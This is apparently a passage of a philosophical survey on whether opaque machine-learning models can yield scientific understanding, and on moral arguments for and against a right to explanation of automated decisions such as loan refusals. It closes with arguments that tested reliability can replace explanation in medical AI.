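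J. D. Trout warns that the feeling of understanding is unreliable, and his warning applies to all of these accounts. De Regt can accept it because his criterion concerns an ability that others can check, for example by asking a scientist what would happen to the pressure of a gas if its container were larger.

### Sullivan's case against blaming opacity

Most of these views seem to imply that opacity limits understanding. Emily Sullivan disagreed in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the paper that most later contributors answer. She thinks the main obstacle to understanding is *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is supposed to capture.

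She starts with a model of segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling built with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and this repeats until no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated, even though a coin can stay where it is when only 30% of its neighbours match it.

Schelling's model gives a *how-possibly* explanation of segregation, which is that mild preferences about neighbours' race could segregate a city even without institutional racism. A *how-actually* explanation would be that these preferences did segregate a particular city, and establishing that requires finding out why people there move. About twenty years later, research on real neighbourhoods gave Schelling's idea some limited support, which closer study of the model would not have provided. The explanation doesn't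 depend on whether the model runs on a computer or a checkerboard, or on how a particular coin moved.

Sullivan makes the same point with factorials, such as 7! = 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040. A climate scientist can use a routine that computes them without knowing its steps. Scientists can ignore such details deliberately, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) credits the philosopher Meskhidze with distinguishing this method from opacity that scientists cannot avoid. Sullivan accepts that understanding would be very limited if people knew only a model's inputs and outputs. But she thinks the developers of a deep network know more, including how they trained and tested it. They can also use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output.

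She then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. One distinguishes melanoma from harmless moles in photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so Sullivan thinks the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy, at least on white skin, which most of its training photographs showed.

Another network, Deep Patient, learned from the hospital records of over 700,000 people and predicts 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia. It did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that doctors test for diabetes at so many routine check-ups that having had the test is little help in predicting who will become ill. The network therefore seems to rely partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. Sullivan concludes that researchers can use Deep Patient to form hypotheses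 about disease, but that it does not yet explain why people fall ill.

The last network compared photographs from dating sites. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it identified the gay man 91% of the time. Its developers offered this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both faces and sexual orientation. But the network also picked up on grooming and conventions for profile pictures, which have nothing to do with those hormones. Sullivan concludes that it gives no understanding of the origins of sexual orientation. She argues that opacity can't explain why the three networks differ in the understanding they give, since all three are equally opaque. She thinks the difference comes from the link between each model and the phenomenon it is meant to explain.

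### Räz and Beisbart's reply

Räz and Beisbart replied that the comparison cannot show that opacity is harmless, because opacity was the same throughout. Similarly, growing seedlings in three pots with the same poor soil but different amounts of water may show that water matters, but it cannot show whether the poor soil harms the seedlings.

They also reject the analogy with factorials, because everyone who uses a factorial routine knows which function it computes, while nobody can state the function that a network for reading handwritten digits computes except by pointing to the network. There are 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, possible images of 28 by 28 pixels even if each pixel is only black or white, and the standard collection for this task has labels for 70,000. The checkerboard is also a poor comparison, because Schelling chose its rules himself and they are simple enough to reason about.

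They also do not accept that Deep Patient offers a how-possibly explanation of disease. It shows that people can predict schizophrenia from medical records, but a how-possibly explanation of schizophrenia would have to name a possible cause.

They argue mainly that researchers do not know why deep networks work on new cases. In one experiment they cite, Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of training images, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "aeroplane". The networks still learned the training set, which they could do only by memorising it. Networks of the same kind, trained on the correct labels, do well on images that were not in their training set, and theorists had only partly explained the difference. Developers who do not know why a network succeeds may not notice when it succeeds for the wrong reasons.

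Sullivan could answthat a network which succeeds for the wrong reasons has a bad link to the world, so this is still link uncertainty. Räz and Beisbart reply that the two problems are not independent, because learning what a model relies on is one way to find out whether its link is good. Sullivan's example of the dating photographs supports them, because her case against that network depends on knowing something about the network itself, namely that it used grooming.

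Räz and Beisbart concede that Sullivan is right about a weaker kind of understanding. *Objectual understanding* is knowledge of a subject and of how things in it are connected, even if the connections are only statistical. A network that finds a correlation between two symptoms adds to this knowledge without explaining either symptom. The dispute is therefore partly about which standard to apply. Sullivan's claim is plausible for objectual understanding, but Räz and Beisbart seem to have the stronger argument about knowing *why* something happens.

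Sullivan has since given opacity a larger role. *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, also from 2022, deals with inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. She argues that greater risk calls for stronger evidence linking the model to the world and for more transparency about the model. On this view, a biologist who uses a network to choose which gene to study next might need to know little about how it works, but a hospital that wants to withdraw a drug because of the same network's output would need to know more.

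### Models that discover what nobody can describe

Florian Boge argues that the difficulty lies in what a network has learned. He starts from the premise that the weights inside a deep network, such as the one that predicted pupils' grades, don't represent anything in particular, so a scientist can interpret only its inputs and outputs.

Boge distinguishes between not knowing how a network learned and not knowing what it learned. He agrees with Sullivan that scientists can often accept the first kind of opacity. The second worries him more, because it concerns the patterns in the data that make the predictions succeed. He cites a study in which networks given only basic measurements of simulated particle collisions did nearly as well as when they were also given quantities physicists had derived from those measurements. The networks had apparently learned equivalent information on their own.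 Researchers could recognise it only because physicists already had concepts for it, such as the mass of a particle that decays before reaching the detector.

Scientists studying something new may lack the concepts they need to understand it. Michael Faraday took about two decades to fully develop the idea of magnetic lines of force. Boge imagines a network that sorts collision data without labels and flags a group of events that no existing theory covers. Physicists could confirm that the events are real but be unable to say what sets them apart. He thinks this could create an unprecedented gap between discovery and understanding, though he grants that physicists might eventually find the new concepts, as they did with quantum theory.

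*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede 2022) is more optimistic. Duede thinks philosophers are gloomier than scientists because they have not looked at how scientists use these models. He relies on an old distinction between the *context of discovery*, in which someone thinks of a hypothesis, and the *context of justification*, in which people establish whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail. Chemists did not need to understand the daydream, because they could test the structure. Similarly, when a network suggests a hypothesis, the network's opacity need not weaken the justification.

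This argument seems right when people can state the hypothesis and test it without the network. In Boge's scenario they cannot state it. In other cases they may be able to state the results but not check them all, for instance if a network produces a million predictions and a laboratory can test only fifty. Confidence in the untested predictions then depends on how accurate the network has been before, so the network is no longer only a source of ideas.

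Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, accepts that something is missing but thinks Sullivan has misidentified it. She compares machine-learning models to *phenomenological models*, which describe a regularity accurately without giving its cause. Rydberg's formula for the light that hydrogen gives off is a well-known example:

1/λ = R × (1/*n*² − 1/*m*²)

Here λ is the wavelength, R is a constant, and *n* and *m* are whole numbers with *m* larger than *n*. With *n* = 2 and *m* = 3, the formula gives the red line at about 656 nanometres. For some 25 years, until Niels Bohr's model of the atom, physicists could use the formula without knowing the mechanism behind it, even though its link to the world was excellent. Jensen argues that users of machine-learning models are often in the same position, and she calls their problem *mechanism uncertainty*. The melanoma network fits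 her description well, because the correlation between a mole's appearance and cancer is sound but does not explain why some moles turn malignant.

### Oh and Jin's argument

Better engineering may not remove these difficulties. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even if a network predicts a phenomenon perfectly and a post-hoc explanation describes the network perfectly, the explanation need not describe the phenomenon.

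They set out the situation as a chain:

*f* ← *h* ← *g*

Here *f* is the process in the world, *h* is the network and *g* is the explanation. Each arrow points from an approximation to the thing it approximates. A scientist checks the network's reliability by comparing its outputs with what happened, and the explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the network. Neither comparison involves *how* the world produces its outcomes, so she cannot learn this from the two together, even if both results are good.

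Oh and Jin work through three cases, ordered from least to most favourable to the network. The first involves networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers used to label left and right on an image. The maps were faithful, since swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. But the positive and negative images came from different sources, which the markers helped to identify, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps highlighted markers and lungs in the same way, so people had to use their own knowledge of X-rays to tell which was relevant.

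Suppose that sick patients are positioned differently from healthy ones at every hospital researchers can test. A network that relies on posture will then make the same predictions as one that relies on the lungs, and testing more of these patients cannot distinguish the two. Researchers would need a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture, which they might create by altering an image, or a ward that positions everyone alike. They would look for such a ward only if they already suspected that a network was using posture.

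Finally, suppose that the network is right about every possible input and uses no misleading clue. A lamp with two switches, *x* and *y*, can illustrate this case. Write 1 for up and 0 for down, and suppose the lamp is lit when exactly one switch is up. Two formulas predict it perfectly:

- lit = |*x* − *y*|
- lit = *x* + *y* − 2*xy*

Faithful explanations of the two formulas describe a subtraction in one and a product in the other. In an ordinary house, two wires run between the switches, and the lamp lights when both switches connect to the same wire. Neither formula represents these wires, so neither would predict that after cutting one wire, the lamp would light with only one of the two switch combinations that used to light it.

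A network might still happen to work as the world does, and a scientist who trusted a faithful explanation of the network would then believe something true. But she would have the same evidence if the network worked differently from the world. Oh and Jin conclude that she would be right by luck, and so would not know that she was right.

They consider the reply that scientists could build the causal structure into the network from the start. They say this can work, but the scientists must already know or assume that structure. The network may still develop its own processes below the level of detail the scientists specified.

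A faithful explanation of a reliable network can still support a how-possibly claim, which suggests that the world may depend on a certain feature, but it cannot show that the world actually does. A description of a network becomes a hypothesis worth taking seriously only if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from better-understood systems, or can at least be tested.

The argument seems sound for claims about mechanisms, but it depends little on whether the model is opaque. A researcher who can read every term of *x* + *y* − 2*xy* learns no more about the wiring than one with a network. So the argument gives no reason to prefer interpretable models for understanding the world. On this point it supports Sullivan, who also looked outside the model for the missing evidence.

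The weakest point in Oh and Jin's argument is probably the claim that reliability carries no information about structure. They count an answer to "what would happen if this part were different?" as a claim about structure. If researchers also tested the lamp model on houses with cut wires, a model that passed would have got some of those answers right. Oh and Jin can reply that the experimenters supplied this information by deciding to cut the wires. That is true, but it means the gap depends on which tests people run, and experiments can narrow it.

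### Oh's earlier defence of post-hoc methods

Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that post-hoc explanations can produce scientific knowledge if researchers combine them with expertise and test what the explanations suggest. Oh calls this "mediated understanding". He also argues that an explanation can be useful while being only approximately true, provided its users say where it stops being reliable. He calls this "bounded factivity".

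His main example was Klein and colleagues' study of pancreas tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Researchers have traditionally focused on beta cells, which make insulin. The network that best recognised diabetic tissue relied instead on two other cell types and on nerve structures. Explanations of the networks also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the tissue itself and found that, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, the clusters of hormone-producing cells lay closer to fat cells in people with diabetes. They proposed that signals from the fat might impair the clusters.

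The study fits the later argument well. The researchers used the explanations to decide where to look, then established by measurement that the distances differed. The idea about signals from fat is still a how-possibly claim, because a shorter distance could also result from the disease. The two papers therefore recommend much the same practice.

They differ over what the explanation contributes. In 2024, Oh compared accepting a post-hoc explanation of a network with accepting a simple model of the world, since both represent something complicated imperfectly. Oh and Jin reject that comparison, arguing that a simple model represents the world, while a post-hoc explanation represents the network. This is a retreat from the earlier defence, and the diabetes study supports it, because the finding about distances would stand even if the explanations that prompted it were unfaithful.

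### Which goals opacity affects

Scientists have goals other than understanding mechanisms. Humphreys has argued that machine learning pushes people away from the centre of science, because networks represent the world in ways that people may be unable to interpret. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) argues that this is true for some goals and false for others. He says scientists have *epistemic control* over a tool to the extent that its behaviour meets their field's standards and someone can trace, in the field's terms, how it reached its result. For example, biologists have a good deal of control over the standard method for copying DNA, because they can check each step against accepted benchmarks.

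Ratti's main example is cancer genomics. Biologists who want to explain a cancer try to identify the parts involved and how they act on one another. Networks tend to perform better with more inputs, but a model with thousands of interacting inputs is too large to turn into an account of a mechanism. Biologists also want to sort tumours into molecular types. Opacity does little harm here, because they can check a network's sorting against clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing how it sorted them. But the check depends on the quality of the measurements, and it could miss a misleading clue that happened to agree with all of them.

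He also points out that people choose the data, the measure of success and the problem itself, so they keep some control over even the most opaque network. But the available tools can also influence those choices. If the tools are good at classifying tumours and bad at explaining them, biologists may drift towards classification without deciding that explanation matters less.

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that AI tools could lead scientists in general to produce more while understanding less. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do because a tool predicts it well. They may believe they are exploring every hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit the tool. They may also take the tool to be objective, although it reflects the data and choices of the people who made it. If many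 scientists rely on the same few tools, fewer will work in ways that could expose these mistakes.

Messeri and Crockett support their warning with research on how people overestimate their own understanding, not with measurements of scientists who use AI. De Regt's criterion suggests a way to test the warning. Researchers could ask scientists who have used an AI tool to predict, without it, what would happen in an unfamiliar case, and compare their answers with those of colleagues who never used the tool.

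## Moral arguments that people are owed reasons for automated decisions

Many philosophers think that a lender that uses an automated system to refuse someone a loan owes her some explanation. A scientist who cannot explain a network's output can usually run more tests before relying on it, but the applicant can't, and she has no loan in the meantime. Philosophers disagree about why she is owed an explanation, and the reason affects what the lender should tell her. Someone planning her next application needs different information from someone who suspects that the lender never considered her case properly.

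### Knowing the rules

In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, officials arrest Josef K. and eventually execute him without ever telling him the charge. He cannot obey rules he does not know, and he cannot show that anyone has misapplied them. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that he lacks *informed self-advocacy*. By this she means a group of abilities: having a say in what the rules are, adjusting one's behaviour to them, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

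1. When people cannot avoid an institution that has power over them, they have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy.
2. Opaque rules and decisions threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.
5. Therefore, people have a right to explanations from such institutions.

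A lender can count as unavoidable even though nobody forces people to borrow, if they would lose too much by doing without credit.

Vredenburgh thinks people need two kinds of explanation. One gives the rule and the main reasons for it, which people need to argue against the rule or show that someone misapplied it. The other gives the rule and what generally causes the outcome the rule is meant to reward, such as repaying a loan. Neither has to describe how the model processed a particular application.

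Vredenburgh defends the third premise with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh denies that evidence of unfairness makes explanations unnecessary, because most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father. Without the employers' reasons for thinking the test relevant to the job, they would probably not realise there was anything to challenge.

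The fourth premise is harder to defend. A short explanation may omit whatever mattered, while a detailed one tailored to each person is expensive to produce and hard to use. Vredenburgh answers that institutions owe people only a high-level description of the rules, along with free help from experts in using it, like the help caseworkers give in welfare offices.

A general description of how a program works is sometimes enough to reveal an error. To detect welfare overpayments, the Australian government used a program that spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. A seasonal worker who earned 26,000 dollars in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned about 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including the fortnights when he rightly claimed benefits. Anyone who knew the method could see why his debt notice was wrong without knowing anything else about how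 the program had handled his case.

Some systems may be too complex for any short description to be accurate. Vredenburgh argues that the explanation owed in these cases depends on the stakes. An institution that imposes serious harms or distributes things people are entitled to may not use a procedure whose rules those people have no chance to understand. If it distributes other benefits, rougher explanations can be enough, as long as the people competing for the benefits are equally able to use them. She treats credit as an entitlement, so a lender might have to give up an accurate neural network that nobody could describe.

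Cordasco and colleagues argue that the interest in self-advocacy is not always enough to justify less accurate decisions. Explanations serve that interest only if they are true and someone can check them independently. Cordasco and colleagues argue that meeting both conditions makes decisions less accurate when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go, as they may when hiring a research director. The objection is probably weaker for a lender, which knows in advance that it wants borrowers who repay. Cordasco and colleagues accept that institutions sometimes owe detailed explanations, but on grounds of legality, fairness and trust.

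### Being able to plan

Suppose someone needs a loan to buy a car, the car to get to a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. If the lender refuses, the whole plan fails. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, build their argument on cases like this:

1. A good life involves long-term plans, and people have little reason to make them unless they can trust that they will be able to recover from setbacks.
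2. Algorithms and bureaucracies control access to many of the things that people need for their plans.
3. People can recover from an unfavourable decision only if they have some way to get it reversed and know what it would take.
4. Therefore, institutions should make sure that people have such a way and know about it.

People who are never refused also benefit. The philosopher Philip Pettit points out that we value friends partly because they would stand by us if things went badly, even if things never do. Similarly, an applicant who gets her loan on the first try can plan with more confidence if she knows she could have recovered from a refusal. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano offer a second argument for the same conclusion, aimed at followers of Kant, who base human dignity on the capacity to choose goals and direct one's own life.

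They use "recourse" broadly, to include contesting a decision based on faulty records. They suggest that every refusal should come with a notice that lists changes that would lead to a favourable decision and includes a contact for the person to use if she believes she already meets the listed conditions.

Advice about what to change is not much use if the rule changes first. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that she needs to earn 15,000 more. She finds a better job and now scores 11 − 6 = 5, but the lender has meanwhile raised the pass mark to 6. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano think the lender should honour its earlier advice, at least until an expiry date it gave her at the start. If the lender had instead lowered the pass mark to 4, an extra 10,000 would have been enough, and she should benefit from the new rule.

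They also object to letting programmers decide which changes are realistic. An undocumented immigrant, for example, may be unable to open a savings account, which earlier researchers assumed any applicant could do. If even the easiest change is too burdensome, they want the institution to admit this, because otherwise people who cannot make the change may blame themselves.

The argument from recourse may not be an argument for explanations at all. In *From Explanation to Recommendation* (2022), Emily Sullivan and Philippe Verreault-Julien propose that recourse is a problem of recommending actions rather than explaining decisions. A lender could give an applicant excellent advice about how to qualify next year while telling her little about why it refused her this year. If the argument from recourse succeeds, it supports a duty to give advice more directly than a duty to explain.

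One objection is that recourse gives the most work to the people with the least time and money for it. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, make a similar complaint about individual rights to explanation, which they think can create an illusion of remedy. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano reply that the rich already have recourse, since they can pay a lawyer to make a parking ticket go away, and that the aim is to distribute it more fairly. That is a good reason not to abandon recourse, but a notice alone would not distribute it much more fairly. Letting relatives or appointed representatives act on a person's behalf, as Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also propose, would probably do more.

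### Giving the case due consideration

An applicant might have no plans to reapply and no error to correct, and still feel that the lender treated her badly because it did not really consider her application. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, develop this complaint:

1. Decision-makers owe the people they decide about due consideration, both in how they handle the evidence and in how they act on it.
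2. Decision-makers who use opaque systems sometimes fail in these duties.
3. Such a failure is a weighty reason against using the system.
4. Therefore, there is sometimes a weighty moral reason against using an opaque system.

The duties about evidence require the decision-maker to use accurate evidence, to consider the relevant evidence available, and to exclude evidence that is morally inadmissible. Suppose the applicant missed both payments while she was in hospital and sent the lender a letter from her doctor. A formula with no place for the letter ignores relevant evidence about her. A network with 200 inputs might use inadmissible evidence, if it inferred her religion from her purchases and counted it against her. The duties about action concern such things as the rule that turns a prediction into a decision. A lender could predict her risk of default perfectly and still set the pass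 mark without considering the harm to the people it turns down.

On this view, an explanation matters mainly because it can reveal how the lender treated her. If the lender ignored the doctor's note, a clear letter afterwards would not make up for it. The argument also applies to a loan officer who decides by hand without reading the file, which helps to answer the objection that critics demand more of machines than of people.

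The argument is weakest where it infers a failure of consideration from opacity. A lender can sometimes show that it considered the right evidence without following the network's steps, for example by excluding some information from the inputs and testing how the outputs respond to the rest. The second premise is therefore plausible as Grant and colleagues state it, with the qualifier "sometimes", but it would be much harder to defend for every opaque system.

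Dishaw (2025) holds that justifying an algorithmic decision requires conveying the reasons for that particular decision, which such tests would not do. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) cites this as opposed to its own view, that justification concerns the use of a model for everyone it might affect. The difference matters when a model is accurate but imperfect. If the lender can show only that its network is right for about 90% of applicants, it has to give everyone the same justification, including the people it wrongly refuses. Meeting Dishaw's requirement would be more satisfying for them, but it is much harder, because the lender may be able to think of good reasons for refusing an applicant without knowing whether those reasons affected her score.

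### Showing that power is legitimate

Seth Lazar's argument is about political power. Taylor (2023) summarises it in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, and it can be set out like this:

1. The people who authorise the use of power must be able to determine whether those who hold it are using it legitimately and with proper authority.
2. Automated decision-making intensifies existing relations of power, so this requirement applies to it.
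3. People cannot determine whether such power is legitimate unless someone can explain the systems involved.
4. Therefore, those who exercise power through automated systems must be able to explain them.

Lazar calls the first premise a publicity requirement. It applies most clearly to a public office that decides about welfare or parole, since citizens authorise its power. It is less clear who authorises a private lender. Its shareholders do in one sense, but an applicant has no say in that. The most natural answer may be the public, through the laws that permit and regulate lending.

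Someone could accept the publicity requirement but reject the third premise, because citizens might need to know only that a competent auditor has examined the system. But citizens would then need some way to judge the auditor, and a certificate alone would tell them little. An auditor who published the system's purpose, rules and error rates would come closer to meeting the requirement, but would also have explained a good deal about the system.

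The arguments would require the lender to provide quite different things. All of them assign the duty to the lender, because it makes the decision, even if another firm wrote the software.

| Argument | Who should get the information | What it concerns | What the lender would have to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vredenburgh: self-advocacy | All applicants, with expert help | The rule | The formula in outline, the reasons for deducting points for missed payments, and what generally helps people repay loans |
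| Venkatasubramanian and Alfano: planning | The refused applicant or her representative | The single decision | A change that would get her the loan, such as 15,000 more income, with a deadline and a way to appeal if her record is wrong |
| Grant and colleagues: due consideration | The refused applicant | The way of deciding, and so the choice of system | Grounds for thinking that it considered the relevant evidence and nothing that it should have excluded |
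| Dishaw: particular reasons | The refused applicant | The single decision | Why an income of 40,000 and two missed payments justify refusing her |
| Lazar: legitimate power | The people who authorise the power | The choice and operation of the system | Who authorised the formula, what it is for, and how people can check that the lender keeps to it |

### Whether institutions owe this much

Taylor agrees that explanations can help people protect their autonomy and detect unfairness, but doubts that there is a right to them. She points out that naming a factor that made a difference is often not enough. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage and tells the applicant that her short loan history was decisive. The bank might use loan history because it shows that people handle credit responsibly, or merely because it correlates with wealth. The second reason would be less fair, so to judge the bank's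 fairness, the applicant needs to know why it used loan history.

Taylor sees three obstacles to giving such explanations. With complex systems, nobody may be able to identify what made the difference to a decision. A machine has no reasons of its own, and she compares asking it for reasons to asking a cloud why it rained on her. Finally, a right to explanation would subject banks, hospitals and governments to far more scrutiny than anyone applied to bank managers and actuaries.

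The point about machines is the weakest objection to the arguments above, because the lender has reasons even if its network does not. Somebody chose to predict default, chose the data and set the pass mark. Taylor accepts that a system may reflect its owner's reasons in this way, but says companies typically hide them. A right to explanation could change that practice. Her point about complexity is stronger, especially against Dishaw, who wants the reasons for each decision.

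Vredenburgh replies to the objection about extra scrutiny that institutions already give reasons in many settings. British employers have to keep records of why they disciplined someone, and American lenders have to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. These examples show that institutions can manage to give outline reasons, but not that they can manage the level of detail Taylor thinks people would need to judge fairness.

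In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue more broadly against three proposed rights: a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on the idea that institutions must justify themselves to citizens by shared principles, and a right to a general explanation of a whole system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure the good it is meant to provide. They also see no reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies in other areas. They grant that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are "too rare and scattered" to support a right.

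Suppose one of the missed payments on the applicant's record was the bank's mistake. An audit of the lender's overall results would almost certainly miss the error, but the applicant could find it by reading her own file. She would not need an explanation of the formula, which supports Karlan and Kugelberg. But if the lender used 200 inputs, she might find ten doubtful entries and have no idea which was worth disputing. How often people are in that position is an empirical question.

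Taylor proposes judging automated systems by their outcomes. She argues that if a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough to justify a response, whatever the reasons behind its decisions. This is a good way to find patterns of harm that no single applicant could see, but it helps much less when a person wants to know what to do after a refusal. Taylor acknowledges that someone still has to work out how information about outcomes could protect autonomy.

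### Whether people could use the explanations

According to Huang and Grote, Grote and Paulo (2025) argue that people need both statistical literacy and knowledge of the subject to interpret algorithmic explanations correctly, and that institutions cannot assume laypeople have either. The applicant who read "income: −2" and tried to raise her income to the average made this sort of mistake. Grote and Paulo compare the alternative to public trust in science, where experts test the results and other people rely on institutions to make sure the experts are competent.

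The objection is strong against feature attributions and weaker against plain rules. Most people can understand a rule that deducts three points for each missed payment. Counterfactual explanations are also easy to understand, although Huang and Grote doubt that they reveal enough errors to support many challenges. Vredenburgh's free experts would help with harder cases, but they would make the right more expensive. Without the experts, a lender's explanations would mostly benefit people who already had a lawyer or an accountant to ask.

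### Gaming the rules

Institutions often worry that people will exploit rules once they know them. Suppose the lender also adds three points for having a savings account, because savers tend to repay. If the lender publishes this rule, the applicant can open an account, put one dollar in it and raise her score from 2 to 5. She gets the loan without becoming more likely to repay it. If enough people do the same, a savings account stops being a useful sign of who will repay, and the lender's predictions get worse for everyone.

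Partly because of such effects, de Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, recommends full transparency only for oversight bodies, at least for now. That would partly satisfy Lazar's argument, since a public body could check how the lender uses its power. It would not help the applicant plan unless the lender also told her what she could change.

Vredenburgh replies that explanations should tell people what causes good outcomes, which encourages them to pursue those causes rather than signs of them. This works only if the rule rewards the causes. The applicant may learn that steady saving helps people repay, but if she also knows that an empty account earns three points, she can open one instead of saving.

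Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue instead that if people can easily fake what a rule measures, it may be a bad rule, and that institutions should regularly check how far their measures have drifted from what they care about. They add that some manipulation may be justified, as when a Black job-seeker changes his name to get past a biased screening program. Gaming is therefore a reason to choose inputs that are hard to fake, and sometimes to keep details secret, but it doesn't justify stopping an applicant from seeing the payments a lender has on record for her, because she can't change her payment history by reading it.

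### Someone to answer for the decision

Accountability requires that someone is answerable for a decision and able to correct it. An institution can explain its decisions well without being accountable for them. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who learns that a lender refused her because of a short credit history and too much debt relative to her income. She knows why she was refused but may have no evidence to show that the lender was wrong. The paper argues that people in her position need access to that evidence before a dispute reaches court.

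An institution can also be accountable to some extent without explaining its model. Suppose the lender employs an officer who checks every complaint against the original bank records and can overrule the score. She could correct the wrongly recorded payment even if the lender used a network that nobody understood. A complaint that the network had scored correct records badly would be harder to resolve, because she would need her own standard for who should get a loan and the authority to apply it against the network's output.

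Vredenburgh adds that an appeals process does little good if people cannot tell whether they have grounds to appeal. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) says that work on explainable AI has concentrated on helping people change their own circumstances and largely neglected helping them correct wrong decisions.

Huang and Grote note that developers and institutions have to show that a model is reliable, but someone who contests a decision has to find the error herself. Vi Simpson, an Indiana state senator, described how this burden grew when the state tried out automated welfare decisions. People refused welfare for "failure to cooperate" had once been able to phone their caseworker and ask which document or signature was missing, but after the change they had nobody to call.

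## Arguments that tested reliability can replace explanation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century without being sure why it works. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used such cases to argue against requiring medical AI to be explainable. He reasoned that if doctors may rely on a drug because trials show that it works, they may rely on an opaque system for the same reason. Several other philosophers think that *reliability*, meaning how often a system's outputs are right in the conditions where people use it, can replace explanation.

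### Treatments that nobody can explain

London cites Aristotle, who noticed that people with experience often get better results than people with only a theory. Someone who has learned that chicken keeps people healthy gives more useful advice than someone who knows that lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean. London thinks much of medicine is based on such experience. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the relevant causes, but doctors rarely know so much about a disease. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last phase of trials fail there.

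Plausible theories have also hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to milder operations for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people got cancer and died more often than the comparison group.

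London concludes that regulators should treat opaque systems much as they treat drugs, by approving each system for particular uses, requiring tests on data from varied settings and trials comparing it with current care, and continuing to check the results afterwards. He thinks that preferring simpler but less accurate models, without evidence that they benefit patients in some other way, will lead to deaths.

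The comparison with drugs is a better argument for relying on clinical trials than for relying on accuracy figures. A drug trial shows what happens to patients when doctors use the drug. Developers often test a diagnostic model on stored records instead, which shows only how often its outputs match the answers already recorded. London asks for both kinds of test, but regulators have not always required both. Babic, Gerke and colleagues reported in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that most AI-based medical devices had reached the US market by a route that usually requires no clinical trial, only evidence that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. These devices were therefore often used on patients without either an explanation of their outputs or a clinical trial to replace it.

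### Grounds for trusting a calculation

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the argument a basis in the theory of knowledge. According to *reliabilism*, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Someone who reads the temperature off a good thermometer is justified in believing it, even if she has no idea how thermometers work. Durán and Jongsma apply this to a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. An oncologist is justified in believing that a dose is right if the program is reliable, and there are four kinds of evidence that it is:

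- Developers have compared its calculations with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They have checked that its results do not depend on some arbitrary feature of the model.
- Similar methods have a record of success, and people know where they failed.
- Experts in the field have examined and endorsed it.

Giving experts a role in judging reliability rules out some systems that pass a simple accuracy test. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) gives the example of a program that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on test photographs, but it would not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face is a poor guide to crime.

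Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations could serve the same purpose. Suppose a second program draws a diagram of how the first one chose a dose. The oncologist needs a reason to believe the diagram, and the program that drew it may be just as hard to follow. This is a good argument against relying on post-hoc explanations alone, but it does not apply to an interpretable model that calculates the dose itself, because that model needs no second program to explain it.

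Their position on transparency is also unclear. They present their account as not requiring transparency, but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an algorithm is reliable. If the later statement is right, reliability cannot fully replace explanation, because people would need some insight into a system to know that it was reliable.

They do not claim that reliability settles what a doctor should do. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby will probably develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both are putting safety first, and both can accept the prediction.

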